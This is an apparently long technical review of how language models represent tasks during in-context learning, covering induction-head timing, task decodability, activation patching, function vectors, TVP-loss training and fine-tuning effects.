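A single training run can't show how much of its timing is due to chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten Pythia runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They gave each model a sequence of numbers that begins to repeat and looked for the first checkpoint whose top prediction was the correct next number.

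Runs of the same size learned this at very different steps. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In tests, models also learned suddenly, and at unpredictable times, to complete patterns and to work out which person in a sentence receives something.

Variation in this ability doesn't have to mean equal variation in when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the training settings predict when induction heads begin to form. If each step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the number of steps is approximately

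$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference, and the timing varied little across three seeds in each of six settings. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula predicts that the score begins to rise after about 390 steps. This is compatible with the timing Yin and Steinhardt report, since their few checkpoints could easily miss the start of the rise.

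Aoyama and colleagues tracked how strongly the best head attends to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model's top prediction on a particular prompt became correct. A model can have induction heads for some time before they are strong enough to determine its answer. Aoyama and colleagues also saw accuracy rise slightly later than the attention score in one of their own models.

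Few-shot accuracy and the function-vector score both depend on the model's answers, so the steps at which they rise may vary more between runs than the step at which induction heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt found the same order of appearance in their seven Pythia models, but each model is a single run, and all seven were trained on the same data in the same sequence. Kapl and colleagues found this order with different data, again with one run per model. The order is therefore more credible than the exact step numbers. The step numbers are also imprecise because eight checkpoints leave long gaps in which a head could change suddenly. Averaging over heads and tasks can hide such changes too, as it did in the small models of Minegishi and colleagues.

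An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests a way to test whether the function-vector heads form late. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint at which a model succeeded and put them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint lacked little besides those patterns. Researchers could do the same with the outputs of function-vector heads. If outputs from late in training worked in a checkpoint from before step 16,000, the heads would have been the missing part. If they didn't, the earlier model might lack the knowledge to use them, or might represent tasks differently.

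## Task decodability and in-context accuracy in large language models

Task decodability (TD) measures how well an observer can use a model's hidden states to tell tasks apart, whether or not the model answers correctly. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) used TD to test their encoding-decoding account on large language models in *Emergence of Abstractions*, the first version of their paper on task vectors. TD and accuracy usually rose together. But one kind of extra training more than doubled accuracy without changing TD, and naming the task in the prompt brought TD close to its maximum while accuracy stayed at about a third.

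### Labelling a hidden state by its neighbours

To calculate TD, researchers run a model on prompts whose tasks they know. They save the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after a chosen layer. For each saved state, they find the $k$ most similar ones and take a vote. If $z_i$ is the real task of prompt $i$ and $\hat z_i$ is the most common task among its neighbours, then

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat z_i = z_i]$$

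where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Han and colleagues set $k = 10$ and $N = 100$.

Suppose seven of a state's ten nearest neighbours come from AND prompts, two from OR prompts and one from a NOR prompt. The vote labels the state AND, which is correct if the state came from an AND prompt. If 43 of 100 states get the right label, task decodability (TD) is 0.43. Random labels would give a TD of about 0.17 with six equally common tasks.

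The label doesn't depend on the margin of the vote, so four to three to three gives the same label as seven to two to one. The vote also depends on distances computed over the whole hidden state. If the states differ mostly because of their queries, those differences can outweigh a small but consistent task signal. A trained classifier can learn to give those differences little weight, so a low TD doesn't show that the task information is missing.

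TD also depends on which tasks are compared. If half the prompts were about capitals and half about arithmetic, differences in vocabulary alone would push TD towards 1. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and therefore compared tasks with similar inputs.

### Six parts of speech and six operators

In the part-of-speech tasks, the model reads a sentence and must give the first word of a hidden type: noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. For "She quickly put the old lamp on the table", the answer is "lamp" if the hidden type is noun and "quickly" if it is adverb. The sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*, and each contains all six types, so any sentence could belong to any task.

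In the bitwise tasks, the model is given two five-digit binary numbers and has to combine them digit by digit with a hidden operator. The table shows the answers for 10110 and 11010, and how common 1s are in the answers when the input digits are random.

| Operator | Gives 1 when | Answer | Average share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both digits are 1 | 10010 | 25% |
| NOR | Both digits are 0 | 00001 | 25% |
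| OR | At least one digit is 1 | 11110 | 75% |
| NAND | At least one digit is 0 | 01101 | 75% |
| XOR | The digits differ | 01100 | 50% |
| XNOR | The digits match | 10011 | 50% |

Most of the experiments used four demonstrations, which are almost always enough to identify the operator. Identifying it requires seeing its output for two 0s, two 1s and a mixed pair. Four demonstrations contain 20 pairs of digits, which include all three kinds more than 99% of the time. So when a model confuses two operators, it is rarely because the prompt is ambiguous.

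Each family also has a Null class with no rule to infer. Its demonstrations pair a sentence with a randomly chosen word from it, or two binary numbers with random digits. Null prompts show what the hidden states look like when a model can't find a task. If a real task's hidden states overlap with those from Null prompts, the model has probably not recognised that task.

### Which tasks separate in Llama and Gemma

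In Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues found that all the tasks overlapped with Null after one demonstration. By ten demonstrations, many had their own clusters. AND, OR, noun and pronoun were among the clearest, while XOR, XNOR, adjective and preposition still overlapped heavily with Null. Task decodability rose with more demonstrations, but more for some tasks than others. It peaked in the middle of the 32-layer network, at layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for bitwise arithmetic. Hendel and colleagues had also found their best layers at intermediate depths.

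Tasks with higher task decodability (TD) generally had higher accuracy. Tasks that overlapped with Null tended to have low accuracy and to gain less from further demonstrations. The same correlation appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In these models, the pattern was clearest for the noun, pronoun, verb, AND, NAND, OR and NOR tasks.

Han and colleagues suspect that models recognise these tasks better because the tasks appeared more often in the training data. That is plausible for AND and OR, but NAND and NOR rarely appear in ordinary text.

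Alternatively, the model's hidden states may reflect little more than how common 1s are in the example answers, which would distinguish AND from OR but not AND from NOR. The four operators that stood out are the ones whose answers contain unusually many or unusually few 1s. XOR and XNOR give as many 1s as 0s on average, as does Null. Counting the 1s in four example answers would identify the right operator out of six about 42% of the time, and the model's TD on these tasks was 0.43. Matching the inputs across tasks doesn't remove the difference in how common 1s are, because the outputs are also in the prompt.

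The correlation between TD and accuracy can also have other causes. Adding demonstrations raises both, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Task difficulty can also affect both. To recognise XOR from demonstrations, a model has to check whether the answers fit XOR, which takes much the same skill as producing them.

Activation patching gives better evidence that the hidden states matter. Han and colleagues replaced the states at the layer with the highest TD with an average over 100 prompts, either from the correct task or from Null:

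| Average inserted | Parts of speech | Bitwise arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| From the correct task | Accuracy rose by about 14% | Accuracy rose by about 2% |
| From Null | Accuracy fell by about 15% | Accuracy fell by about 6% |

These figures are averages over six tasks, and the effects were larger for tasks with clearly separate clusters. For the other tasks, Han and colleagues suggest that the model had failed to infer the task, so the average of its hidden states had little effect.

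### OLMo-7B checkpoints and a recurrent model

Han and colleagues also measured TD and part-of-speech accuracy in checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 500,000 of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of the OLMo-2 models. Both rose gradually and at about the same time. Of their results on large models, this one comes closest to showing that tasks separate during training.

The result fits Han and colleagues' account, but it's weak evidence for it. Most abilities improve during pretraining, so many pairs of measurements would rise together. The curves come from one run and one family of tasks, and they don't show whether better separation caused the better accuracy. Han and colleagues say the link needs further study.

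*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) describes a similar development for steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. Across several model families, steering became effective at different stages of training for different concepts, as the concepts became easier to separate with a linear boundary. This makes it more plausible that control develops gradually as separation improves, although the study concerns concepts in general rather than tasks inferred from demonstrations.

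TD also correlated with part-of-speech accuracy in Mamba-2 8B, according to the web page for *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. The paper's appendix describes a small two-layer recurrent network of a different type, but its plot is labelled Mamba-2 8B, which matches the web page. Mamba-2 is a recurrent model that updates a running state as it reads instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens, so task encoding doesn't seem to require attention. A summary of the task would be even more useful to a recurrent model, since it can't go back to the demonstrations when the query arrives.

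### Changing the model or the prompt

To test whether better encoding improves accuracy, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They applied LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, to either the first ten layers or the last ten. They fine-tuned separate models for the two families, each on 10,000 samples, and computed the loss only on the answers. In another experiment, they stated the task in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model.

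| Tasks | Change | TD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise | None | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Bitwise | Last ten layers tuned | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Bitwise | First ten layers tuned | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Parts of speech | None | 0.68 | 25.5% |
| Parts of speech | Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% |

Tuning the first ten layers roughly doubled task decodability on the bitwise tasks and more than tripled accuracy. The tuned model was nearly perfect on every operator except XNOR, whose states had overlapped with those of Null before tuning. Tuning the first ten layers also worked better on parts of speech, by about 37 percentage points. Better task encoding may well explain much of this advantage.

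But early layers do more than encode the task. Tuning the first ten can also change how the model represents individual digits or lines up the two numbers, and those changes affect the input to all 22 later layers. To isolate the effect of task encoding, one could tune the first ten layers on prompts that name the operator, which should do little to improve the model's ability to infer it. If accuracy on ordinary prompts rose just as much, the gain would have come mostly from something other than better task encoding.

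Tuning the last ten layers (23 to 32) could not have changed TD, which Han and colleagues measured at layer 13. For the same prompts, the hidden states at layer 13 are identical before and after tuning, so TD had to stay at 0.43.

The accuracy of 66.3% is more informative because it is too high for a model that picks the right operator only 43% of the time. Two different operators can agree on a pair of numbers, but with random digits they do so in at most $(3/4)^5$ of cases, or 24%. AND and XNOR, for example, agree unless both numbers have a 0 in the same place. So even if every wrong choice were as lucky as possible, accuracy could not exceed

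$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.24 \approx 0.57$$

The tuned model must therefore have used task information that the nearest-neighbour vote at layer 13 missed. That information may have been in the hidden states in a form the vote couldn't detect, or later layers may have attended to the demonstrations and inferred the operator from them. In either case, accuracy can rise a lot without better encoding of the kind TD measures.

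When the prompt included an instruction like "Find the first noun in the sentence", the task could be decoded almost perfectly, but the model still gave the wrong word about two thirds of the time. On these tasks, the model seems to have more trouble carrying out the instruction than working out what the task is. Naming the task helped more in bitwise arithmetic, where inferring the operator was apparently a larger part of the problem.

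However, a TD of 0.97 may overstate how well the model encodes the task. The prompts for different tasks now contain different words, so an observer can tell the tasks apart by those words even if the model does nothing with them. In the bitwise prompts that named the operator, TD was high from the earliest layers, before the model could have done much processing. Han and colleagues also warn about this effect.

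### A readable task need not be usable

A more general weakness of TD is that an observer may be able to read information the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues found an example in their study of "just-in-time" task representations. Each example in their prompts repeats the same formatting tokens: Q, a colon, a line break, A and a second colon. Classifiers could identify the task at nearly all of these tokens, but for most tasks only the second colon gave a vector that worked in a zero-shot prompt.

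The classifiers could have told tasks apart by vocabulary, since a translation prompt and a colour-counting prompt contain different words. They still did well on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, such as choosing the first item or reversing the list. The Gemma 3 results largely held in three Qwen3 models, although some of the other tokens gave partial transfer in those models.

The task information a classifier could read looked similar at tokens that yielded a working task vector and at tokens that didn't. In Gemma 3 27B, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting tokens other than the second colon, then tested it at that colon. It identified every task correctly outside the list group and was right about 75–80% of the time within it.

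Position accounts for part of the difference. Li and colleagues partly restored performance on some tasks by moving the state from the colon after Q to the colon just before the answer. The state contained usable information but had little effect at its original position. So a transplant can fail because the vector lacks the right information or because it is in the wrong place.

Longer answers show that task information can stay in a usable form only briefly. One set of prompts required a different task for each word, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector from the colon before the answer usually restored only the first task. To restore the later ones, Li and colleagues had to patch the comma before each answer with the state from the matching comma in a full prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, this gave the right next answer 41% of the time, compared with less than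 1% when they patched the comma with the colon's vector. The usable form of each task apparently develops shortly before the model applies it, while the overall task can be decoded throughout the prompt.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" if an observer can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed models a random walk across it. As the walk continued, words from neighbouring squares came to have similar hidden states, so the models had encoded the layout. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and a new word to apply it to.

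The four open models that Lepori and colleagues tested did poorly. Accuracy was only about 40% even in the better cases, on a four-by-four grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so they could often learn the rule when given the layout in plain text. The hidden states of the same words also reflected the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. A model can therefore encode a structure in one part of a prompt and fail to carry it over to the part where it is needed.

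A signal can also be in the right place but point in a direction that the model doesn't use. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, analysed this for signals that encode the answer, such as whether a film review is positive. Suppose the hidden states are $(1, 0)$ for positive reviews and $(-1, 0)$ for negative ones, but the model's output step uses only the second entry. A linear classifier could then separate the reviews perfectly even though the model did no better than chance. Yang, Cho and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the model's accuracy can't exceed that of the best linear classifier on its hidden states. It reaches that limit when the states separate in the direction that the output step uses and no other word scores higher than the two labels.

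In that study, demonstrations barely improved this separation over zero-shot prompts, and most of the gain in accuracy came from better alignment with the output. Task clusters could similarly lie in directions that have little effect on the later layers. This is only an analogy, because the study separated hidden states by the answer to the query, not by the task.

### The reply from patching

The objection is weaker against TD than against classifiers that read arbitrary tokens, because TD uses the hidden state just before the answer, where Li and colleagues found transferable vectors. More importantly, Han and colleagues changed those states as well as reading them.

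Inserting the average hidden state for the correct task raised part-of-speech accuracy by about 14%, which is the best evidence that the states contain usable information. The harm done by the Null average could come from disruption, since overwriting a hidden state can damage a computation whatever the replacement is, but disruption can't easily explain an improvement. The correct task's average comes from many prompts and contains nothing specific to the current query, so something in it must have helped later layers do the task. The effect was also larger for the tasks that separated more clearly, as one would expect if readable and usable information tend to go together.

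Patching the whole hidden state doesn't show whether the model uses the same information as the nearest-neighbour vote. Tang and colleagues came closer to answering this by patching only a small subspace of the state, but their tasks were factual relations, so the result doesn't directly apply to part-of-speech or operator tasks.

The reply is much less convincing for bitwise arithmetic. Patching in the correct task's average raised accuracy by only about 2%, and patching in the Null average, which represents "no task", lowered it by only about 6%. If the model depended entirely on the task information in the patched state, the Null average should have removed most of its ability. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer by other routes. This also fits the large gain from tuning only the last ten layers.

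Nadaf found that a model's answer was readable but steering failed in only three of 72 combinations of task and model, all with Mistral models. This doesn't settle whether the same holds for TD, which concerns the task rather than the answer. Function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32, so a vector can evidently start a computation many layers before its result becomes readable.

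### Reading and steering across checkpoints

Han and colleagues did not patch the OLMo-7B checkpoints, so the rise in TD doesn't show when the information became usable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared reading with steering in Pythia checkpoints. Their problem is simpler than inferring a task. The prompt lists several pairs of words, followed by distracting text and a request for the partner of one word.

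They first trained a classifier to read the right partner from the hidden state. When the classifier's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the classifier's. Early in training, at step 8,000, this slightly lowered the accuracy of Pythia 1.4B, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At step 143,000, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The finished model's hidden state therefore often contained the right answer in a form the classifier could read, but the model gave that answer only after the push.

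To find out why steering improved, it helps to compare it with a push towards the true answer. These are the shares of Pythia 1.4B's errors that each push corrected:

| Training step | Towards the true answer | Towards the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% |

By step 8,000, the later layers already responded well to steering in the right direction, but the classifier rarely chose that direction. Most of the later improvement could therefore have come from the classifier reading the information more accurately. In terms of the encoding-decoding account, the model could act on the information before it could be read reliably, whereas Han and colleagues propose that the two develop at the same time. The evidence is limited because the layer that Ravulapalli and Chadha steered changed between checkpoints. In Pythia 6.9B, the response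 to the true answer developed more slowly, rising from 13% to 46% and then 87% at the same three steps.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also explain why a classifier that is right where the model is wrong doesn't prove that the model lost the information on the way to its output. A model could always give answer A a score of 0, and give answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. It would always choose A, but its scores would always reveal the right answer. On the errors of Pythia 1.4B's last checkpoint, a classifier that read the final hidden state did no better than one that read only the scores of the possible answers. The mistakes could therefore come from how the model ranked the answers, even if the information survived in the scores.

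## Changing training to strengthen task vectors

Ordinary training rewards a model for correct answers, wherever in the network it stores the task information. Yang and colleagues added a training term, TVP-loss, that also rewards the model for storing the task in one usable vector. With TVP-loss, 8-layer transformers whose task vectors had been almost useless formed vectors that worked nearly as well as the demonstrations. TVP-loss makes the test for a task vector part of training, whereas their experiments with prompt format and sliding-window attention had influenced task vectors only indirectly.

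### TVP-loss step by step

Take a two-layer model and a prompt that demonstrates doubling: $z$, 1, 2, 3, 6, where $z$ is the placeholder token. A training step then works like this:

1. Run the prompt with a further input, say 4, and let the model predict the output, as in ordinary training. If it predicts 8.1, the squared error is 0.01.
2. Save the hidden state at the last demonstrated output, 6, after layer 1.
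3. Start a separate run that contains only the placeholder and a new input, say 5. After layer 1, overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let layer 2 finish this run. If the model predicts 7 instead of 10, the squared error is 9.
5. Add the two errors and adjust the weights to reduce the total, 9.01.

Training does this after every example in the prompt. If $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and the next input $x_{i+1}$, and $h_i^L$ is the hidden state at the $i$-th output after layer $L$, the model's weights $\theta$ are chosen to minimise

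$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\underbrace{\ell\big(f(x_{i+1}),\, M_\theta(P_i)\big)}_{\text{in-context loss}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(f(x_{\text{test}}),\, M_\theta([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^L)\big)}_{\text{TVP-loss}}\Big]$$

The error from step 4 trains both layers. Layer 1, which produced the vector while reading the demonstrations, learns to produce a more useful one, and layer 2 learns to apply it. Yang and colleagues fix $L$ before training, which also removes the need to search for the right layer afterwards.

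### Results in 8-layer models

Yang and colleagues trained 8-layer models on linear regression, sinusoidal regression and token offset, with the task vector formed after layer 1, 3, 5 or 7. In task vector prompting, ordinary models did little better than guessing. Models trained with TVP-loss came close to in-context performance when the vector formed at an intermediate or late layer. The choice of layer made little difference to in-context performance itself.

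Layer 1 may be too early because the model has hardly begun to combine the examples. Each input and its output occupy separate positions, so one attention layer may have to combine each input with its output before another can summarise the pairs. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The training improved task vector prompting, as intended, without making in-context learning worse. The second result is more informative because it indicates that an 8-layer model has enough capacity for a usable task vector. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why ordinary training produced such weak ones.

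The result doesn't show that the model uses the vector when the demonstrations are present. In a normal run, the query can still attend to every demonstration, so the model could learn one method for full prompts and another for inserted vectors. Swapping the vectors of two tasks during normal runs would show how much the model relies on them.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues also tested the trained models on full prompts of kinds absent from training. The table compares models trained with TVP-loss to ordinary ones.

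| Trained on | Tested on | Effect of TVP-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Quadratic regression, with each input entry squared | Slightly better with the vector at layer 5 or 7 |
| Linear regression | Logistic regression, outliers or noisy outputs | Equal or slightly better at layer 7 |
| Linear regression | Scaled-up weights or inputs | Worse at layer 7 |
| Sinusoidal regression | A square root in place of the sine | Better |
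| Sinusoidal regression | Logistic regression, outliers, noise or tripled weights | Equal or better at layer 3 |
| Token offset | A switch to another task at the sixth position | Much better |

The added loss gives the clearest benefit when the task switches within the context. Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps the model filter out earlier examples that no longer apply. That is plausible for token offset, where a single example usually identifies the task, so a model that keeps a running summary could replace the old task after one example of the new one.

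The regression results are weaker evidence. The best layer differs between tasks, and picking it after seeing the results makes the gains look larger than they would be for a layer chosen in advance. The square-root test is also odd. $w^\top x$ is negative about half the time and then has no real square root, so the test must have excluded or altered those cases.

The failure on scaled-up numbers limits the claim that a strong task vector makes a model robust. A vector can encode the right weights while the later layers still multiply inaccurately outside the training range. The summary-vector models of Mittal and colleagues had the same weakness.

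### Documents without labelled examples

In the regression experiments, training prompts and test prompts had the same format. Language models mostly learn from continuous text, so Yang and colleagues also tried two artificial languages.

Each document in the GINC dataset comes from one of five hidden Markov models, which is its latent task. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states, and each state makes some visible tokens more likely than others. The transformer had eight layers and trained on documents of 768 tokens, a quarter of which were dashes inserted at random. For TVP-loss, the researchers sampled ten more tokens from the same hidden Markov model, inserted a dash among them, and replaced the transformer's hidden state at that dash after layer 5 with its hidden state at a dash in the 768-token document.

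Each test prompt was a series of short fragments, such as "a b c - d / e f g - h / i j k -", and the model had to supply the token after the last dash. Training with TVP-loss improved both in-context learning and task vector prompting. It also helped when random tokens replaced 10% of the answers in the prompt, and when the hidden Markov model changed at the second fragment. A vector from a single prompt was enough, probably in part because the model only had to distinguish five tasks.

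The added loss may also have helped because, unlike the long documents, it gave the model practice at completing short fragments, which made up the test prompts. To test this, a control model could be trained on the same extra fragments without an inserted vector.

The second language, RegBench, uses 100 finite automata, each with up to 20 states. An automaton's current state determines which tokens may come next, and any of these counts as a correct answer. Each prompt contained 32 sequences from one automaton. With the vector at layer 4 of an 8-layer model, TVP-loss greatly improved task vector prompting but only slightly improved in-context learning. The model also performed better when four of the 32 answers were random or four of the sequences came from a different automaton. Ordinary training on RegBench already includes series of separate sequences, so the smaller gain fits the idea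 that practice with fragments helped on GINC.

No published work appears to use TVP-loss in the full-scale pretraining of a language model. Yang and colleagues leave wider use to future work. One obstacle is that the loss needs a new query from the same task as the demonstrations. An artificial language can supply one on demand, but ordinary text isn't labelled by task. Two passages from the same document might be used instead, as in the GINC experiment, though a real document can involve many tasks. Some tasks, such as reversing a sequence, may also need information that one vector can't carry.

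If the method did scale, it could reduce the computation needed for long prompts. After layer $L$, the model could attend only to the task vector and the query instead of the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar masking cut the computation of pretrained language models by 45%.

### Forcing the task through a bottleneck

TVP-loss encourages a model to form a task vector but doesn't prevent it from reaching the answer in other ways. Mittal and colleagues prevented this by giving the query access only to a vector summarizing the examples, and found no general advantage over ordinary transformers. They repeated the comparison on linear regression with different numbers of inputs, prompt lengths and model sizes. The ordinary transformer reliably did better on queries spread more widely than in training, unless the summary-vector model had the correct formula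 for using its summary. The 2025 conference version of the paper reaches the same overall conclusion.

Three problems tested the models on new combinations of familiar parts. In one, the latent task was the set of genes that an experiment had switched off, and the test used genes that had not been switched off together in training. The others were a pattern-completion puzzle and a game in which potions transform stones. Both kinds of model handled the new combinations fairly well and about equally.

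A bottleneck did help in a similar experiment. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, built regression tasks from six modules. Each module $\theta_m$ is a full set of weights for a small neural network, and a task mixes them according to a code $z$:

$$W = \sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m \theta_m, \qquad y = g(x, W)$$

The network $g$ then uses the mixed weights $W$ to turn an input into an output. Some combinations of modules appeared only in the test. For example, a model might train on tasks that mix modules 1 and 2 and others that mix 2 and 3, then be tested on a task that mixes 1 and 3.

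An ordinary transformer did reasonably well on familiar combinations but failed on new ones. A linear decoder trained only on familiar combinations could still read the code of a new one from the hidden states, so the transformer was recognising the task but not performing it correctly. Kobayashi and colleagues then fed the transformer's output into a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The transformer only had to infer the code, while the hypernetwork learned to turn the code into a procedure. This model succeeded on the new combinations and had a lower error on the familiar ones.

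The bottleneck alone may not explain the improvement. The hypernetwork had the same form as the process that generated the tasks, so the model started with a decoder well suited to them. Mittal and colleagues also got large improvements once they gave their summary-vector model the correct prediction formula. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since in both a compact task representation helps when the part of the network that uses it has a suitable structure.

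That structure had drawbacks. When Kobayashi and colleagues tested tasks whose weights did not come from the six modules, the hypernetwork model failed completely, while the ordinary transformer still had some modest ability. The hypernetwork model also did much worse on new combinations of modules if the modules fell into separate groups that never mixed in training, whereas the ordinary transformer did equally badly whether or not the groups mixed.

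Kobayashi and colleagues also show by construction that a transformer with linear attention can carry out the hypernetwork's computation. The ordinary model therefore failed because of what it learned in training, not because of a basic limit of the architecture. Training prompts can also steer a model towards learning reusable parts. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that models trained on prompts that presented the subtasks first could do unseen combined tasks without examples of them.

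Yang and colleagues cite Kobayashi and colleagues' result to support their own test with the square root, since both involve tasks made of parts. The match is loose because Kobayashi and colleagues recombined parts that the model had seen, while a model trained on sines has never seen the square root.

### Whether ordinary models already learn the task

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han and colleagues attribute the missing advantage to ordinary transformers already learning the latent task. This is compatible with the weak task vectors in Yang and colleagues' deeper regression models if "learning the task" means that the information is somewhere in the network. Those models may hold the task in scattered form, and Kobayashi and colleagues could read the task code from an ordinary transformer.

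It fits less well if it means that ordinary models hold the task in a compact form that later layers use to choose a procedure. In regression, Han and colleagues' patching experiments support this only for a choice among four bases, not for tasks with continuous weights.

The TVP-loss results don't settle the question either. Concentrating the task in one vector left performance on familiar prompts about the same. This could be because the ordinary model already had the same information, but spread out, or because it used an equally good method that doesn't involve inferring the task.

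Even if ordinary models do learn the task, this can't fully explain why the two kinds of model performed alike, because performance also depends on how well a model applies the task. Both of Kobayashi and colleagues' models had readable task codes, but only one could use them on new combinations.

### Fine-tuning for contextual recall

Further training can also teach a model to select knowledge that it already has. Vasudeva and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the answer should be "Greece" and not, for example, the year the temple was built. They fine-tuned a small transformer on bare pairs of subject and answer for half of the subjects, and it could then infer which type of fact to give for the other half too.

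The model could not have learned the facts about the other half from fine-tuning, so Vasudeva and colleagues propose that it learned a new way to recall them. During pretraining, the wording before a fact indicates its type, while during fine-tuning the model learns to infer the type from the other answers in the prompt.

For the same number of fine-tuning subjects, prompts with one to five tokens of text in each pair worked about as well as bare pairs. The text was too short, compared with 80 tokens in pretraining, to identify the type reliably, so the model had to use the other answers. Recall also improved with more subjects in either round of training.

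To explain how this could work, Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a model with a single attention layer. Two of its heads divide the work:

- The relation head adds 1 to the score of every answer of the right type, such as every country.
- The subject head subtracts 1 from every answer that doesn't belong to the subject.

For the Parthenon's country, the correct answer "Greece" scores highest, at $1 + 0 = 1$. "Italy" has the right type but the wrong subject, so it scores $1 - 1 = 0$. "Doric" describes the Parthenon but isn't a country, so it also scores 0, and "Gothic" scores −1.

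After pretraining, the relation head finds the type from a word in the text that names it, but bare pairs contain no such word. Fine-tuning changes the relation head so that it attends to the answers in the prompt, such as Canada and Italy, and maps them to all answers of the same type. Its output is then the same for every prompt about countries, which makes it a simple kind of task vector. The subject head keeps its stored facts and only has to learn to attend to the last subject in the prompt.

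Under strong assumptions about the data, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that one or two steps of gradient descent on each part of these heads are enough. The relation head gets a training signal to attend to the answers only after it has learned which answers belong together. The proof also requires every possible answer, but not every subject, to appear during fine-tuning. Many subjects share a country, for example, so half of the subjects can cover all the countries.

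The score before fine-tuning was near zero because the pretraining data never listed bare pairs. Ordinary text includes lists and tables of such pairs, so a large language model may get similar practice during pretraining.

### Protecting function vectors during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage in-context learning. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one new task after another. After a series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without demonstrations and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five.

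As performance on an old task fell, its function vector usually moved away from the original one, and it moved back when performance recovered. Adding the original vector to the fine-tuned model raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one experiment. In another, subtracting the vector of the newly trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The later layers could therefore still use the old vector, at least in part, so the model had not simply lost the ability to do the old tasks. In Han and colleagues' terms, fine-tuning seems to have harmed task encoding more than task decoding.

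Jiang and colleagues used this to design a training method that adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \alpha_1 \sum_{(\ell,j)\in S} \big\lVert a_{\ell j}^{\text{new}}(x) - a_{\ell j}^{\text{old}}(x) \big\rVert + \alpha_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\, P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x;\, v_t)\big]$$

The set $S$ contains the ten function-vector heads. "Old" refers to the model before it trains on the current task $t$, and "new" to the model in training. The first added term penalises changes in what the heads in $S$ output on the new task's inputs. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the new model's predictions close to those of the old model with the function vector $v_t$ added at layer 9. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the strength of each term.

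On the classification series, ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama 2 7B Chat's average score with demonstrations from 54.4 to 27.7 on a set of general tasks. With the added terms, the score ended at 53.2. Across four fine-tuning methods and four benchmarks, the terms raised this model's scores by an average of 17.5 points with demonstrations and 5.4 without. One of those methods already discouraged changes to important weights, and the terms raised its scores too, so the benefit doesn't come only from making the model change less.

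The drop in performance on newly trained tasks was sometimes substantial, although Jiang and colleagues call it negligible. In one combination of method and benchmark, Llama 2's average on these tasks fell from 54.2 to 45.5. Mistral 7B's general performance without demonstrations also fell in three cases, by up to 2.4 points.

This method preserves function vectors that pretraining has already produced. TVP-loss, by contrast, can create a usable vector where ordinary training leaves none.

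### Better vectors from an unchanged model

A task vector can also score higher because researchers obtained it in a better way, without changing the model. Yang et al. keep the model's weights fixed and train the vector itself. They insert the vector, measure the probability of the correct answer, and adjust the vector's entries to raise that probability. For antonyms, they used 240 word pairs for training and 160 to check progress. A successful vector shows that the model can respond to such an input, but not that it would produce the same vector from demonstrations.

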